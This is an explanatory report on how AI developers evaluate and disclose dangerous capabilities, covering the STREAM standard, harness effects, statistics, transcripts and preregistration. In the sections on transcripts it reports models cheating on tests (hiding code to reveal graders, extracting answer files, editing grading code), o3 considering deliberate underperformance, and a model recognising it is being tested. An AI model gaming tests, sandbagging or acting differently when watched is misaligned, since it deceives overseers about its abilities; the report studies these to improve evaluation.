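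STREAM accepts a rank correlation as evidence that an automated grader agrees with human experts, and its own example reports one of about 0.8. This is a weakness because a rank correlation shows whether the grader and the experts put answers in a similar order, not whether they give similar marks. A grader that took two points off every answer would have a perfect rank correlation with the experts but produce a score that was far too low. When a conclusion depends on whether a score exceeds a threshold, the developer should also report how often the grader was too harsh and how often it was too lenient.

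### Getting the model's best performance

Developers often test a model before they finish training it. If the report doesn't identify the version they tested, readers may take a low score from an early, weaker version as evidence about the released model.

Safeguards cause a similar problem. A model may refuse to answer, as in the fictional biology test, or it may have "unlearned" dangerous knowledge and look ignorant even though an attacker could recover that knowledge. The developer must therefore state which safeguards were active and whether it tried to get around them. For full credit, it must describe how hard it tried or explain why it didn't try. It should also disclose how far refusals affected the result.

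Training a model not to refuse doesn't always raise its test scores, because the extra training can damage other abilities. McCaslin and colleagues point to two chemical and biological tests by OpenAI in which the version with safeguards scored higher than the one without. Ideally, a developer would test both versions and report both results.

The developer must also list the techniques it used to improve performance, including prompts, tools, repeated attempts and further training. Full credit requires details such as limits on computing time, sampling settings and the data used in any fine-tuning. Readers can't tell from the phrase "custom fine-tuning", for example, whether the developer trained the model on relevant biology or on something else.

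A single undisclosed choice, such as the number of attempts allowed per question, can greatly change a model's score. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering each question correctly on any one try. If the developer gives it five independent tries and counts the question as solved when any of them succeeds, the expected score rises from 30% to 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%. Both figures are accurate, but 83% is the better guide to the danger if an attacker could recognise the correct answer among the five, and 30% is better if the attacker would have to guess.

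### One model with scores of 62.7% and 99.9%

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. The test shows how much a harness can affect a result, although it doesn't measure dangerous capabilities.

ARC Prize used two harnesses. Its Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model decides which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that earlier work remains available. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for different levels of reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

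| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The widely reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% are each harness's best result, at different effort settings. At the same setting, the gap between the harnesses ranges from about 36 points at max effort to more than 80 at low effort. Reasoning effort appears to matter enormously in the first column and hardly at all in the second.

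OpenAI had explained the likely cause two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It reported that the official harness discarded the private reasoning of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of play grew too long, the harness also deleted the oldest parts. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra also support its explanation.

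Neither of Astra's scores is wrong. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies' models under equal conditions, and the Provider Adapter is better for finding out what Astra can do with the features OpenAI built for it. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reported that OpenAI relied on the higher score to declare an era of artificial general intelligence (AGI). ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and it now plans to publish clearly labeled results from both harnesses.

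The stronger harness is usually more relevant to a safety decision, because attackers can use the features that come with the product. If a developer ran a long hacking test on a harness that kept deleting the model's earlier work, a low score might reflect the harness more than the model's ability to hack. STREAM would require the developer to disclose at least whether it used a harness, and to describe the harness if the model was acting as an agent.

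### Performance and human baselines

The model performance group covers summary scores, their margins of error and the number of runs. It also requires developers to report results under different test conditions or state that they didn't vary the conditions. ARC Prize's table is a good example, because a developer that publishes results for every setting can't report only the most reassuring one.

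Readers also need something to compare the scores with. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's results on chemical and biological tests only with those of earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. Those results are far more worrying than an improvement over earlier models. The comparison was imperfect, though, because the human scores on the virology test came from a harder format than Gemini's.

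The word "expert" is also too vague to describe a human baseline. STREAM requires a report to give the number of people in the baseline, their fields, and their education or experience. For full credit, the report must also explain how the developer recruited them. In one of STREAM's invented examples, microbiologists average 71.2% on questions about modifying pathogens and 58.3% on questions about delivery. If their average across both subjects were the baseline, a model that scored 65% on pathogen questions might appear to match "the experts" even though it scored below them in their own speciality.

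Test conditions can distort a human baseline in either direction. Experts who are bored, rushed or badly paid will score too low, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is. If experts can search the internet and the model can't, the model may look too weak. Developers must therefore report how much time participants had and what resources they could use. For full credit, developers must also report how they motivated participants and how long participants actually spent on a typical question.

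ARC-AGI-3 shows that a human baseline can be hard to interpret even when the tester documents it well. ARC Prize recruited about 500 members of the public and states that humans can solve every game. Its baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by only those people who finished the level. From the same records, OpenAI estimated that the average tester would score only 48% on the public games. A model that scored 55% on those games would beat the average tester but fall well short of the benchmark's human standard.

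Some tests have no human baseline, perhaps because of cost or legal limits on who may see the questions. The developer must then explain why and offer another comparison, such as a threshold chosen by a panel of experts. Comparing the model with earlier ones is easiest, but it can hide a gradual rise in risk. If each model is accepted because it is only slightly more capable than the last one that seemed safe, the developer may never notice that the models have become dangerous.

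### Conclusions and pass marks

A developer can make almost any result look reassuring if it chooses the pass mark after seeing the result. Suppose the fictional biology team had planned to treat any score above 50% as a warning. After the model scored 54%, the team could raise that threshold to the experts' 60%. Its published report would look the same as one from a company that had chosen 60% from the start.

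Under threat relevance, STREAM requires a developer seeking full credit to state whether it set its score ranges before or after the test. Under interpretation, the developer must state what evidence would have changed its overall conclusion. For full credit, it must also state whether it had registered that view publicly or with a credible outside body. The developer may still change its mind if new information emerges, but it should acknowledge the change.

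The interpretation group has four more criteria:

- The developer must state its conclusion and how it affected decisions about the model. Full credit requires an account of how much each evaluation contributed. Otherwise readers may spend their time on a test that the company barely considered.
- It must predict how much the model might improve over the next three to six months through better prompts and tools. For a model whose weights anyone can download, it must also look 12 to 24 months ahead. A model just below a threshold on release day could cross it soon afterwards.
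- It must indicate how long the safety team had to consider the results before release. A conclusion that the team reached in an afternoon deserves less trust than one that it debated for two weeks.
- It must disclose notable uncertainties or disagreements. A confident conclusion could otherwise hide the fact that several members of the team rejected it.

These criteria depend heavily on the developer's honesty, since outsiders rarely know whether staff disagreed or when managers chose a threshold. Registration with an outside body is the best safeguard because that body holds a dated record. McCaslin and colleagues also admit that outsiders will often be unable to tell when a developer has ignored a criterion that applies only in certain circumstances.

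### What the national institutes advise

*Best Practice* comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI bodies that represents nine countries and the EU. It advises outside evaluators who run existing automated tests, whereas STREAM is mainly for developers who publish reports. Much of its advice covers what evaluators should record and keep rather than publish, including full logs, the version of the test code, and every change to prompts or settings, with the reason for the change and its effect. New York's repealed duty would have required developers to keep similar information.

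The Network agrees with STREAM that evaluators should document safeguards and sampling settings and check automated graders against human judgement. It also covers several problems for which STREAM has no separate criterion:

- Evaluators should improve their prompts on one set of questions and report scores from another. Otherwise they may find prompts that happen to suit those particular questions and overstate the model's ability.
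- They should record which company's servers ran the model, because the same model can perform differently on different services.
- They should report any sign in the model's output that it recognised the test as a test, since it might behave differently in real use.
- They should look for cheating, such as a model finding the answers online.

Setting aside separate questions for the final score makes that score less precise. The guide suggests reserving 20–30% of the questions, as a rule of thumb. In the fictional biology test, that would be 40 to 60 of the 200 questions. Scoring on 50 questions instead of all 200 would raise the margin of error from about 7 points to about 14, if the five runs on each question always agreed. For a small test of dangerous abilities, a developer might reasonably tune on all the questions and say so, because this would tend to overstate the danger, which is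 safer than understating it.

STREAM goes further than the Network's guide on how to interpret results. The guide excludes interpretation, so it doesn't cover how developers use scores to make release decisions.

In the post *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's federal industry department, ISED, gives advice for every kind of evaluation and evaluator. It says evaluators should at a minimum explain the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the results and any conflicts of interest. STREAM requires some information about who wrote and graded a test, but it has no general criterion for conflicts of interest. That's a gap, since an outside evaluator might depend on the developer for money or future access.

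Canada also puts more emphasis on flexibility. ISED warns that overly rigid reporting approaches could encourage gaming or limit innovation. It would let evaluators describe a sensitive dataset with synthetic examples, while STREAM calls for an actual test item with redactions. Synthetic examples are safer, but readers have to trust that they resemble the real questions.

STREAM has been slow to expand. Version 1 was still the latest when Reed and colleagues applied it in October 2025, and it doesn't fully cover red-teaming or human uplift studies. An appendix gives preliminary advice on uplift studies, including that developers should explain how they chose the task and whether they consulted experts. McCaslin and colleagues expect the standard to be relatively easy to extend to cybersecurity or AI self-improvement.

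Other organisations are working on related standards. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that companies report how their safeguards perform on shared benchmarks, including how often they block harmless requests. SecureBio's published principles for its own assessments build on AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

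### The cost of full reporting

Developers could object that they don't have time for all this. Companies release models on tight commercial schedules, and several teams or outside evaluators may each hold part of the information. A safety team that spends its last week before release filling in forms has less time to study the results.

McCaslin and colleagues reply that a fixed template, like their three-page one, could save time. Developers describe the attackers, model versions and standard test settings once, then note only what differs for each benchmark. They can reuse text from their safety frameworks, and outside evaluators can fill in the parts they know best. When McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers, they found that a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria.

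This reply is persuasive for facts that the team must already know, such as the number of questions, the model version and the tools it provided. If nobody at the company knows which version it tested, that is a much more serious problem than the work of reporting it. However, McCaslin and colleagues write only that they "might even be able to save" developers time, and they don't report a trial in which developers used the template against a deadline.

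Recruiting qualified experts for a human baseline, or having them check an automated grader, can take weeks. STREAM reduces this burden by letting a developer earn credit for explaining why it skipped a human baseline, a check on the grader or a comparison of test conditions. A company in a hurry can therefore comply by disclosing what it skipped and why. This takes little time and gives readers a good reason to treat the score with caution, so a tight deadline may justify skipping a baseline but is a poor reason to leave the omission out of the report.

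## Which results and records a report must include

Even a well-described test can mislead if the developer reports only the average score. Readers also need the margin of error, the score on each question, an account of what happened in the transcripts, and a list of the other tests the developer ran.

### Margins of error

Suppose a developer will restrict any model that can answer at least 50% of questions of some kind, and a model answers 45 out of 100. The formula applied earlier to the fictional biology test gives a 95% interval of about 35% to 55%, so the result can't rule out that the model meets the 50% threshold. A score of 45% would rule that out only on a test of about 380 questions or more.

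*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the same formula for independent questions and suggests publishing the standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, beside each score. The standard error here is about 5 points, and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that.

The formula gives an interval that is too narrow when questions come in related groups. If a test asks ten questions about each of 20 laboratory protocols, a model that misunderstands one protocol may get all ten wrong. Miller, who works at Anthropic, found that on a reading test with many questions per passage, the standard error that accounts for these groups was about three times the one from the simple formula. A report should therefore give the number of groups as well as the number of questions.

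Published margins of error may often be too small for other reasons. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that a study by Messing found standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines to be 40 to 60% too small. If that were true of the test above, the real margin would be 17 to 25 points instead of 10.

The simple formula fails when a model never succeeds. If a model fails a hacking task in all ten attempts, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the result were certain. But a model with a true success rate of 26% would still fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05), so ten failures show with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 26%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, the developer would need about 300 failures in a row.

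*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against using the simple formula, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. It recommends other intervals that are easy to compute and more reliable on small tests. Miller accepts the theorem when there are many questions, so the disagreement is mainly about how many are enough. The stricter advice is safer for tests of dangerous capabilities, since a long agent task may get only a handful of runs.

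### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can try again, just as a developer can allow several tries per question. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. This makes the ten failures above much less reassuring, because if the true success rate were 26%, an attacker who made ten attempts would succeed at least once about 95% of the time.

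These figures assume that attempts are independent, and an average success rate can't show whether they are. Suppose a model succeeds in 10% of its runs across ten tasks. It might have a 10% chance on every task, or it might always complete one task and never complete the other nine. With ten attempts at each task, it would be expected to complete six or seven tasks at least once in the first case, but only one in the second. To tell these cases apart, readers need the number of attempts and successes for each task.

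### Marks on each question

Developers sometimes argue that a new model is safe to release because it is no more capable than an older one. Suppose the older model scores 45 on a test of 100 questions and the new one scores 52 on the same questions. The standard error of the difference, calculated from the totals alone, is √(0.45 × 0.55/100 + 0.52 × 0.48/100), or about 0.071, which is 7.1 points. That is about as large as the difference, so the developer can truthfully report no statistically significant increase. However, the 95% interval runs from a 7-point decrease to a 21-point increase.

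Item-level results allow a much sharper comparison. Suppose they show this:

| | Older model right | Older model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| New model right | 42 | 10 |
| New model wrong | 3 | 45 |

The models did equally well on 87 questions, so the difficulty of those questions doesn't affect the comparison. The standard error is now √((0.13 − 0.07²)/100), or about 0.035, and the interval runs from just above zero to about 14 points. The new model is probably better, but the evidence isn't conclusive, because only 13 questions separate the two models and the formula is unreliable with so few. In an exact test, the probability that 13 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 10 to 3 is about 9%. A cautious developer would run more tests before claiming that nothing had changed.

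The same totals could come from a different pattern of gains and losses. If the new model had gained 27 questions and lost 20, the standard error would be about 0.068, nearly as large as the one calculated without item-level results. Readers can't tell which pattern occurred unless the developer publishes the marks for each question.

In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) made such comparisons for more than 100,000 pairs of models. When each model answers each question once, the standard error of the difference is usually close to that of a single model's score. That would be about 0.05 in the example above, so the example is more favourable than most. Averaging several answers to each question helps much more. If only total scores are available, two models that score around 50% on a coding test with 164 questions must differ by about 11 points to be statistically distinguishable.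 With averaged results for each question, a difference of 2 to 4 points is enough.

Repeated answers also make a single model's score more precise, but only up to a point, because the questions are still a sample. In the fictional biology test, the margin on the 54% score was between 3 and 7 points, depending on how often the five runs on each question agreed. If the questions were spread evenly from ones the model never answers correctly to ones it always does, the margin would be about 5 points by Miller's formula, and the experts' 60% would be just outside it. With item-level results, a reader could calculate the margin without that assumption.

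#### Finding bad questions

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and elsewhere argue in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) that developers and researchers should normally publish item-level data (the questions, test conditions, answers and marks) with their scores. They have built OpenEval, a public archive of more than 10.7 million answers from 444 models to over 160,000 questions from widely used benchmarks.

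Their analysis of the archive found faults that averages had hidden. On some questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, models that did well on the rest of the test did worse than weaker ones. This can mean that a question is ambiguous or its answer key is wrong. They also examined a test of basic deduction that describes which animals fear which others, then asks what a particular animal is afraid of. Puzzles with the same correct answer, such as "wolf" or "sheep", tended to have similar results. The scores may therefore partly reflect which animal a model tends to name, not just how well it reasons.

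A developer's private tests would be harder to check this way, because the MMLU analysis compared 66 models and a company may run its own weapons questions on only a few. If the developer published only the marks, without the questions or answers, outsiders could still compare two models or calculate a margin of error, and they would learn little about the test's contents. But nobody could have found the problem with the animal puzzles without seeing the answers.

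The usual objections to publishing item-level data are that it takes extra work and that released questions may end up in training data. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* replies that the answers already exist once a test is over, so the extra work is mostly converting, checking and uploading files. To keep questions out of training data, it suggests holding some back, verifying who gets access, or delaying release. These replies are reasonable for ordinary benchmarks, but delay is less useful for weapons questions because the danger doesn't necessarily fade with time.

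### What transcripts show

In June 2026, METR (2026), a research organisation that tests frontier models, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The test has more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

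Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In some tasks, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade its final answer. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted the runs that involved cheating:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
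|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

The middle interval extends to more than five years of full-time work because discarding the runs left no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. Transformer notes that, by the standard method, Sol was roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos.

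One reason to count success by any means is that an attacker doesn't care whether a model follows the rules. But a real software project has no hidden answer file, so a model that can copy the answer may be unable to do the work. Counting these runs as failures assumes that the model couldn't have completed the task honestly, which nobody knows. METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that Sol didn't reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

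If METR had looked only at which runs passed, it might have reported a time horizon of more than 270 hours without realising anything was wrong. If it had published only the 11.3-hour figure, readers wouldn't have known how much it depended on the treatment of runs that involved cheating. Reports should follow METR's example and give the score under each reasonable treatment. They should also define cheating and state how many runs involved it.

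#### Other faults in transcripts

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, collected faults that they and other evaluators had found by reading transcripts:

- Agents found the answers to hacking challenges in online blogs, or changed the grading code so that it reported success.
- Models refused tasks outright or stopped working on them without explanation, and the tests scored both as failures.
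- Errors in using tools accounted for half or more of the failed tasks in some tests.
- OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it would be penalised for doing too well on physics questions and should deliberately answer incorrectly. In another case, it considered underperforming and then answered honestly.

Only the cheating makes a model look more capable than it is. Refusals, broken tools and deliberate failure make it look less capable, which is the more dangerous error in an impact assessment. The score for o3's honest answer is correct, but it doesn't show that the model had considered deceiving its testers.

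Kirgis and colleagues also examined the airline version of τ-Bench, a test in which an agent deals with simulated customers. They looked for tasks that almost every model failed and that stronger models failed more often than weaker ones. AI judges then read the transcripts alongside the answer key, and the researchers checked the flagged tasks by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks:

- In nine, the answer key contradicted the airline policy that the agent was supposed to follow.
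- In eight, the simulated customer had ambiguous instructions.
- In eight, the database or the grading was wrong.

On average, the 13 models completed 20.8% of tasks on all five tries, or 40.0% when the faulty tasks were excluded. These averages imply that the models had passed the faulty tasks less than 2% of the time. Because the search for faults began with tasks that nearly every model failed, it was better at finding faults that lowered scores than faults that raised them. Requiring success on all five tries suits customer service, where reliability matters, but it would understate a dangerous ability that an attacker needs to work only once.

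In this case, the researchers used item-level results to decide where to look, then read transcripts to find out what was wrong. Sometimes the fault is in the harness, the software that runs agents on a benchmark. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) found a major bug in a harness for τ-Bench and removed the affected results. It warns that without systematic log analysis, such errors can go unnoticed and spread misleading results.

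#### Signs that a model recognises a test

A score doesn't show whether the model recognised that it was being tested, but its reasoning may. METR had access to Sol's raw reasoning and found that the model reasoned about the evaluation environment and showed substantial awareness of its situation.

Finding no such signs is weaker evidence, because a model could learn to hide them. METR worries that a future model with fewer visible faults might only have become better at evading detection. It sees OpenAI's practice of not training against the model's reasoning as a good sign, since such training puts pressure on a model to conceal its intentions. A developer that cites transcripts without such signs as evidence of safety should therefore disclose whether it trained against the model's reasoning.

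#### What to publish from transcripts

A single transcript can run to thousands of steps, and an evaluation can produce thousands of transcripts, so developers increasingly use AI models to read them. Critics object that this adds another unreliable judge and a lot of expense. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one specific behaviour in a transcript is much easier than doing the task, and that reading a few transcripts closely can be worth more than additional runs. They still recommend checking the AI's labels against human ones, ideally on transcripts that were not used to write the AI's instructions.

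A developer could publish a useful summary even if the transcripts stay private. For each evaluation, it could report how many runs involved cheating, refusals, tool failures or signs that the model recognised the test. It could also include the rule it used for each label and how often human reviewers agreed.

Anyone who receives transcripts needs complete ones. A reader needs the agent's full instructions to tell whether it broke the rules, and the grader's decision to spot a grading error. Kirgis and colleagues would include both, along with every tool call and error message. They recommend that developers release logs from internal evaluations by default, with restricted access where necessary. Some public leaderboards, including SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, have begun to publish logs with their scores.

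### Tests that developers leave out

A developer can mislead readers with accurate results by publishing only some of them. Suppose a model's true score is exactly 50%, the threshold in the first example. On a test of 100 questions, it has about an 18% chance of scoring 45 or lower. If the developer runs five such tests with new questions each time, the chance that at least one score is that low is 1 − 0.816^5, or about 64%. Publishing only the lowest score would make the model look safer than it is, and the usual margin of error wouldn't correct for this.

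For a dangerous ability, the highest of many scores is usually the cautious one to report, but it can distort comparisons between models. If a developer tried ten equally good setups on the older model, each with a different set of 100 questions, the best score would exceed the average by nearly 8 points through luck alone. Comparing that score with a single run of the new model could hide the 7-point improvement in the earlier example.

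Developers also test checkpoints, versions of a model saved during training. STREAM calls for reports to state which version produced the published score, but readers also need to know about unpublished scores from other versions. An early checkpoint with less safety training may refuse less and so score higher than the released model. That higher score may be better evidence of what an attacker could get from the released model by removing its safeguards.

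#### A list of every evaluation

The simplest remedy is a list of every evaluation the developer ran on the model and its checkpoints, with the date, the version, the number of runs, and either the result or the reason for leaving it out. Developers may run many small tests while fixing bugs, so the list could be limited to tests that produced a score for an ability covered by the developer's safety framework, with a brief note on any that failed for technical reasons.

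Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) propose something similar in *Evaluation Cards*. Their checklist, compiled from 52 papers on evaluation practice, includes the question "Was the evaluation run on any previous model versions and not reported?" Another item is whether the reported results came from a version other than the released one. A third covers "file-drawer" risks, the danger that unwelcome results stay unpublished, and any legal or strategic constraints that limited publication. Evaluators should also explain how they handled multiple comparisons and the temptation to stop testing once they liked the result.

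The checklist is a draft for experts to review, and most of these items don't yet appear on the Evaluation Cards website. The site combines existing records on 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks and mainly covers what evaluators are likely to have published. Readers can therefore use it to see that a published result lacks details, but not to find tests that a company never mentioned.

Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of published results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the limit on the length of the model's answer. For 180 combinations of model and benchmark, they had results from both the developer and an outside evaluator. The developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outside evaluators' entries contained 16.6% of them on average. Some of the missing settings may appear in documents that the site doesn't collect, so these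 figures probably overstate how much developers leave out.

Of the combinations of model and benchmark, 98.2% had results from only one party, which makes selective reporting hard to detect from outside. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the site's 5% threshold in about half of cases. Selective reporting could explain these differences, but so could different settings or chance, which the threshold does not account for.

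#### Preregistration

STREAM rewards developers for preregistering what evidence would change their conclusion. A fuller preregistration would also cover which tests they will run, how many times, on which model versions, and how they will score refusals and cheating. For example, a developer that had committed to counting cheating as failure couldn't later switch to a method that gave a more convenient result.

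If the plan is sensitive, the developer can publish a cryptographic hash of it, a short code computed from the text. Changing even one word would change the code, so the developer could later show the plan to an auditor and prove that it hadn't been altered. Reuel and colleagues include this method in their checklist. Their website has a field for a preregistration link, but it is empty for every benchmark.

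A developer that departs from its plan should still report the planned result, as METR did when it published its standard figure for Sol alongside the alternatives.

A developer can leave a test out of both its preregistration and its list of evaluations. Outsiders may never find out, although an auditor could compare the list with the company's computing records. A public statement that the list is complete would still help. Under California's SB 53, omitting a test with unwelcome results may be lawful if the summary isn't misleading without it, but knowingly making a false claim to have listed every test of catastrophic risk would probably violate the ban on misleading statements.

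## What developers now disclose and leave out

In spring 2025, even the most detailed reports included no sample questions from their biology tests and didn't specify what result would have changed the developer's conclusion. The newest reports, from autumn 2026, contain more evidence about what models can do, including findings unfavorable to the developer. Readers still can't easily check how a developer got from that evidence to its conclusion.

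### Three reports from spring 2025

Reed and colleagues used STREAM to score the chemical and biological benchmarks in OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They picked reports that were unusually detailed for the time, so their results reflect the industry's better reporting. STREAM did not exist when the companies wrote these reports, so a low score doesn't mean that a company ignored it.

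For each criterion, Reed and colleagues also recorded the best rating that any of the three reports earned on any benchmark. By that measure, the companies together at least partly satisfied 16 of 23 criteria, eight of them fully. (The total is 23 instead of 28 apparently because some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders.) No company came close on any single benchmark. OpenAI did best on ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory protocols, where it at least partly satisfied 11 of the 20 applicable criteria. On its long-form biorisk questions, it satisfied 8 of 22 at least partly.

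The table shows what each company reported about biology. It combines the findings of Reed and colleagues with the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), in which the nonprofit compared seven AI companies. The rows on scores, margins and human comparisons refer to versions of the Virology Capabilities Test, which all three companies used.

| | OpenAI o3 | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
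|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Indicative thresholds, used internally | A threshold for each benchmark | A classification under Google's safety framework |
| Score | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Labelled margin of error | No | No | Yes |
| Human expert score | Yes | Yes | No |
| Full elicitation details | No | No | No |
| Sample question | No | No | No |
| Result that would have changed the conclusion | No | No | No |
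| Most criteria at least partly satisfied on one benchmark | 11 of 20 | 11 of 23 | 5 of 19 |

Each company did something the others could have copied. Only Google gave a labelled margin of error for the virology test. OpenAI clearly explained that it had changed ProtocolQA from multiple choice to open-ended questions, although it was less clear about the format of its virology test. Anthropic published more biology evaluations than most, with over ten on pages 88 to 103 of its system card.

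One of Anthropic's tests shows why a sample question matters. The test had 33 private questions about biological weapons and "specific steps of the weaponization pathway". From the number of questions, a reader can work out a rough margin of error, which would be about 17 points at 95% confidence if a model got half of them right. But the reader can't tell whether the questions asked for facts that a model could look up or for a plan that it had to reason out, or whether a vague answer would have earned full marks. Anthropic could have cleared up much of this by publishing a single redacted question, with far less risk of contamination than releasing the whole test.

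STREAM has no criterion for item-level results or complete transcripts. A company could therefore earn every point while withholding both, and readers could not run most of the checks described in the fictional biology test.

Reed and colleagues acknowledge that their study has limits. It covers three reports and one kind of risk, only one analyst made the initial assessment of Google's report, and other people could reasonably award different marks. The Future of Life Institute's coarser comparison illustrates the last problem. It credits Google with some human baselines, which it puts in brackets, even though Google gave none for the benchmarks that Reed and colleagues scored. An index that records whether a report contains any baseline can easily miss that baselines are absent where readers most need them.

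### Work not reported and work not done

When a report leaves something out, the developer may have withheld it or may never have done the work. Every test has questions, and every run uses some prompt and settings, so a developer that omits a sample question or its elicitation details has chosen not to report something it has. But a developer that gives no margin of error may never have calculated one, and a developer that doesn't say what would have changed its mind may never have decided.

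Google's missing human baseline falls somewhere between these cases. Google may not have tested any experts itself, but other researchers had already published expert scores. Google could have reported those scores without running a new experiment, so lack of time is a weak excuse.

A company can also say that it has tested a model but disclose nothing about the tests, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro in a statement to Fortune. The statement was probably true, but readers could not judge from it whether the tests were any good.

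Human uplift studies are the most important ambiguous case, because they come closest to measuring real danger. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) covers the flagship models of seven companies and lists one such trial, run by Anthropic. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other group could also use a version of Claude without safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric.

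Anthropic's description, on pages 92 and 93 of its system card, gives readers enough to see the trial's main weakness, which is its size. Suppose each group had ten people and the standard deviation of individual scores, a measure of how much people differ, was *s*. The standard error of the difference between the groups' averages would be:

*s* × √(2/10) ≈ 0.45*s*

The 95% margin would be nearly a full standard deviation. A trial of that size could detect a large benefit from using the model but could easily miss a moderate one. Anthropic still deserves credit for reporting the trial, because doing so lets critics point out its flaws.

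For the other six companies, the Institute's table lists "None". This means the Institute found no public record of a trial, but a company might have run one privately. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of AI agents hosted by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, uses better wording. Its entry on Google's Gemini agent lists "None found" under sandboxing, which means confining an agent to a closed computing environment. Developers could remove the ambiguity by listing the standard kinds of test they didn't run. A single line such as "We did not conduct a human trial for this model" would be enough, and it would reveal nothing useful to an attacker.

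### Why developers leave things out

Reed and colleagues suggest several reasons why no company published certain details. Test questions and elicitation methods might help attackers, the methods might also be commercially valuable, and published questions could contaminate later models' training data. The companies may also not have thought some details important. These are guesses by outside researchers, though they match the usual arguments for secrecy.

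Developers interviewed for *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) often treated disclosures about social impact as a low priority unless customers or regulators cared about them. If they treat disclosures about dangerous capabilities the same way, requiring transparency in sales contracts or by law will achieve more than explaining its benefits to companies.

Google says its model cards are only summaries and that Google DeepMind gives the full results in separate safety reports. This is reasonable if every card has a current safety report. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers weapons, hacking, machine learning research and harmful manipulation, and takes a more exploratory approach to misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. But the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) refers readers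 to the Gemini 3 Pro card for its approach to evaluation, so anyone checking the newer model has to confirm that the older description still applies.

OpenAI, as quoted by Reed and colleagues, says that evaluations give a "lower bound" on what a model can do. That is correct, and readers should expect the model's true ability to be higher than its score. How much higher depends on how hard the developer tried to draw out that ability, which is a reason to publish more about elicitation.

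### Social impact

Laws and standards for frontier AI focus on catastrophes, and developers report other harms less thoroughly. Reuel and colleagues scored 186 reports developers published with their models and 183 sources from after release, including research papers and leaderboards. Of the later sources, 152 came entirely from third parties, 13 came entirely from developers, and 18 came from developers that tested their own models alongside competitors'.

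The researchers looked at seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the labour behind training data and content moderation. They found that developers' own reporting was sparse and often superficial, and had declined over time on bias and environmental impact. Outsiders covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously than developers did.

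Anyone with access to a model can ask it thousands of questions and compare the answers, but outsiders can't discover what the company paid its content moderators or how it ran its data centres. They are also limited in testing for dangerous capabilities. A university can run a public benchmark on a released model, but if the model is closed, it needs the developer's help to test a version that doesn't refuse harmful requests. Companies should therefore prioritise disclosing what nobody else can find out, even if that means saying less about what outsiders can measure themselves.

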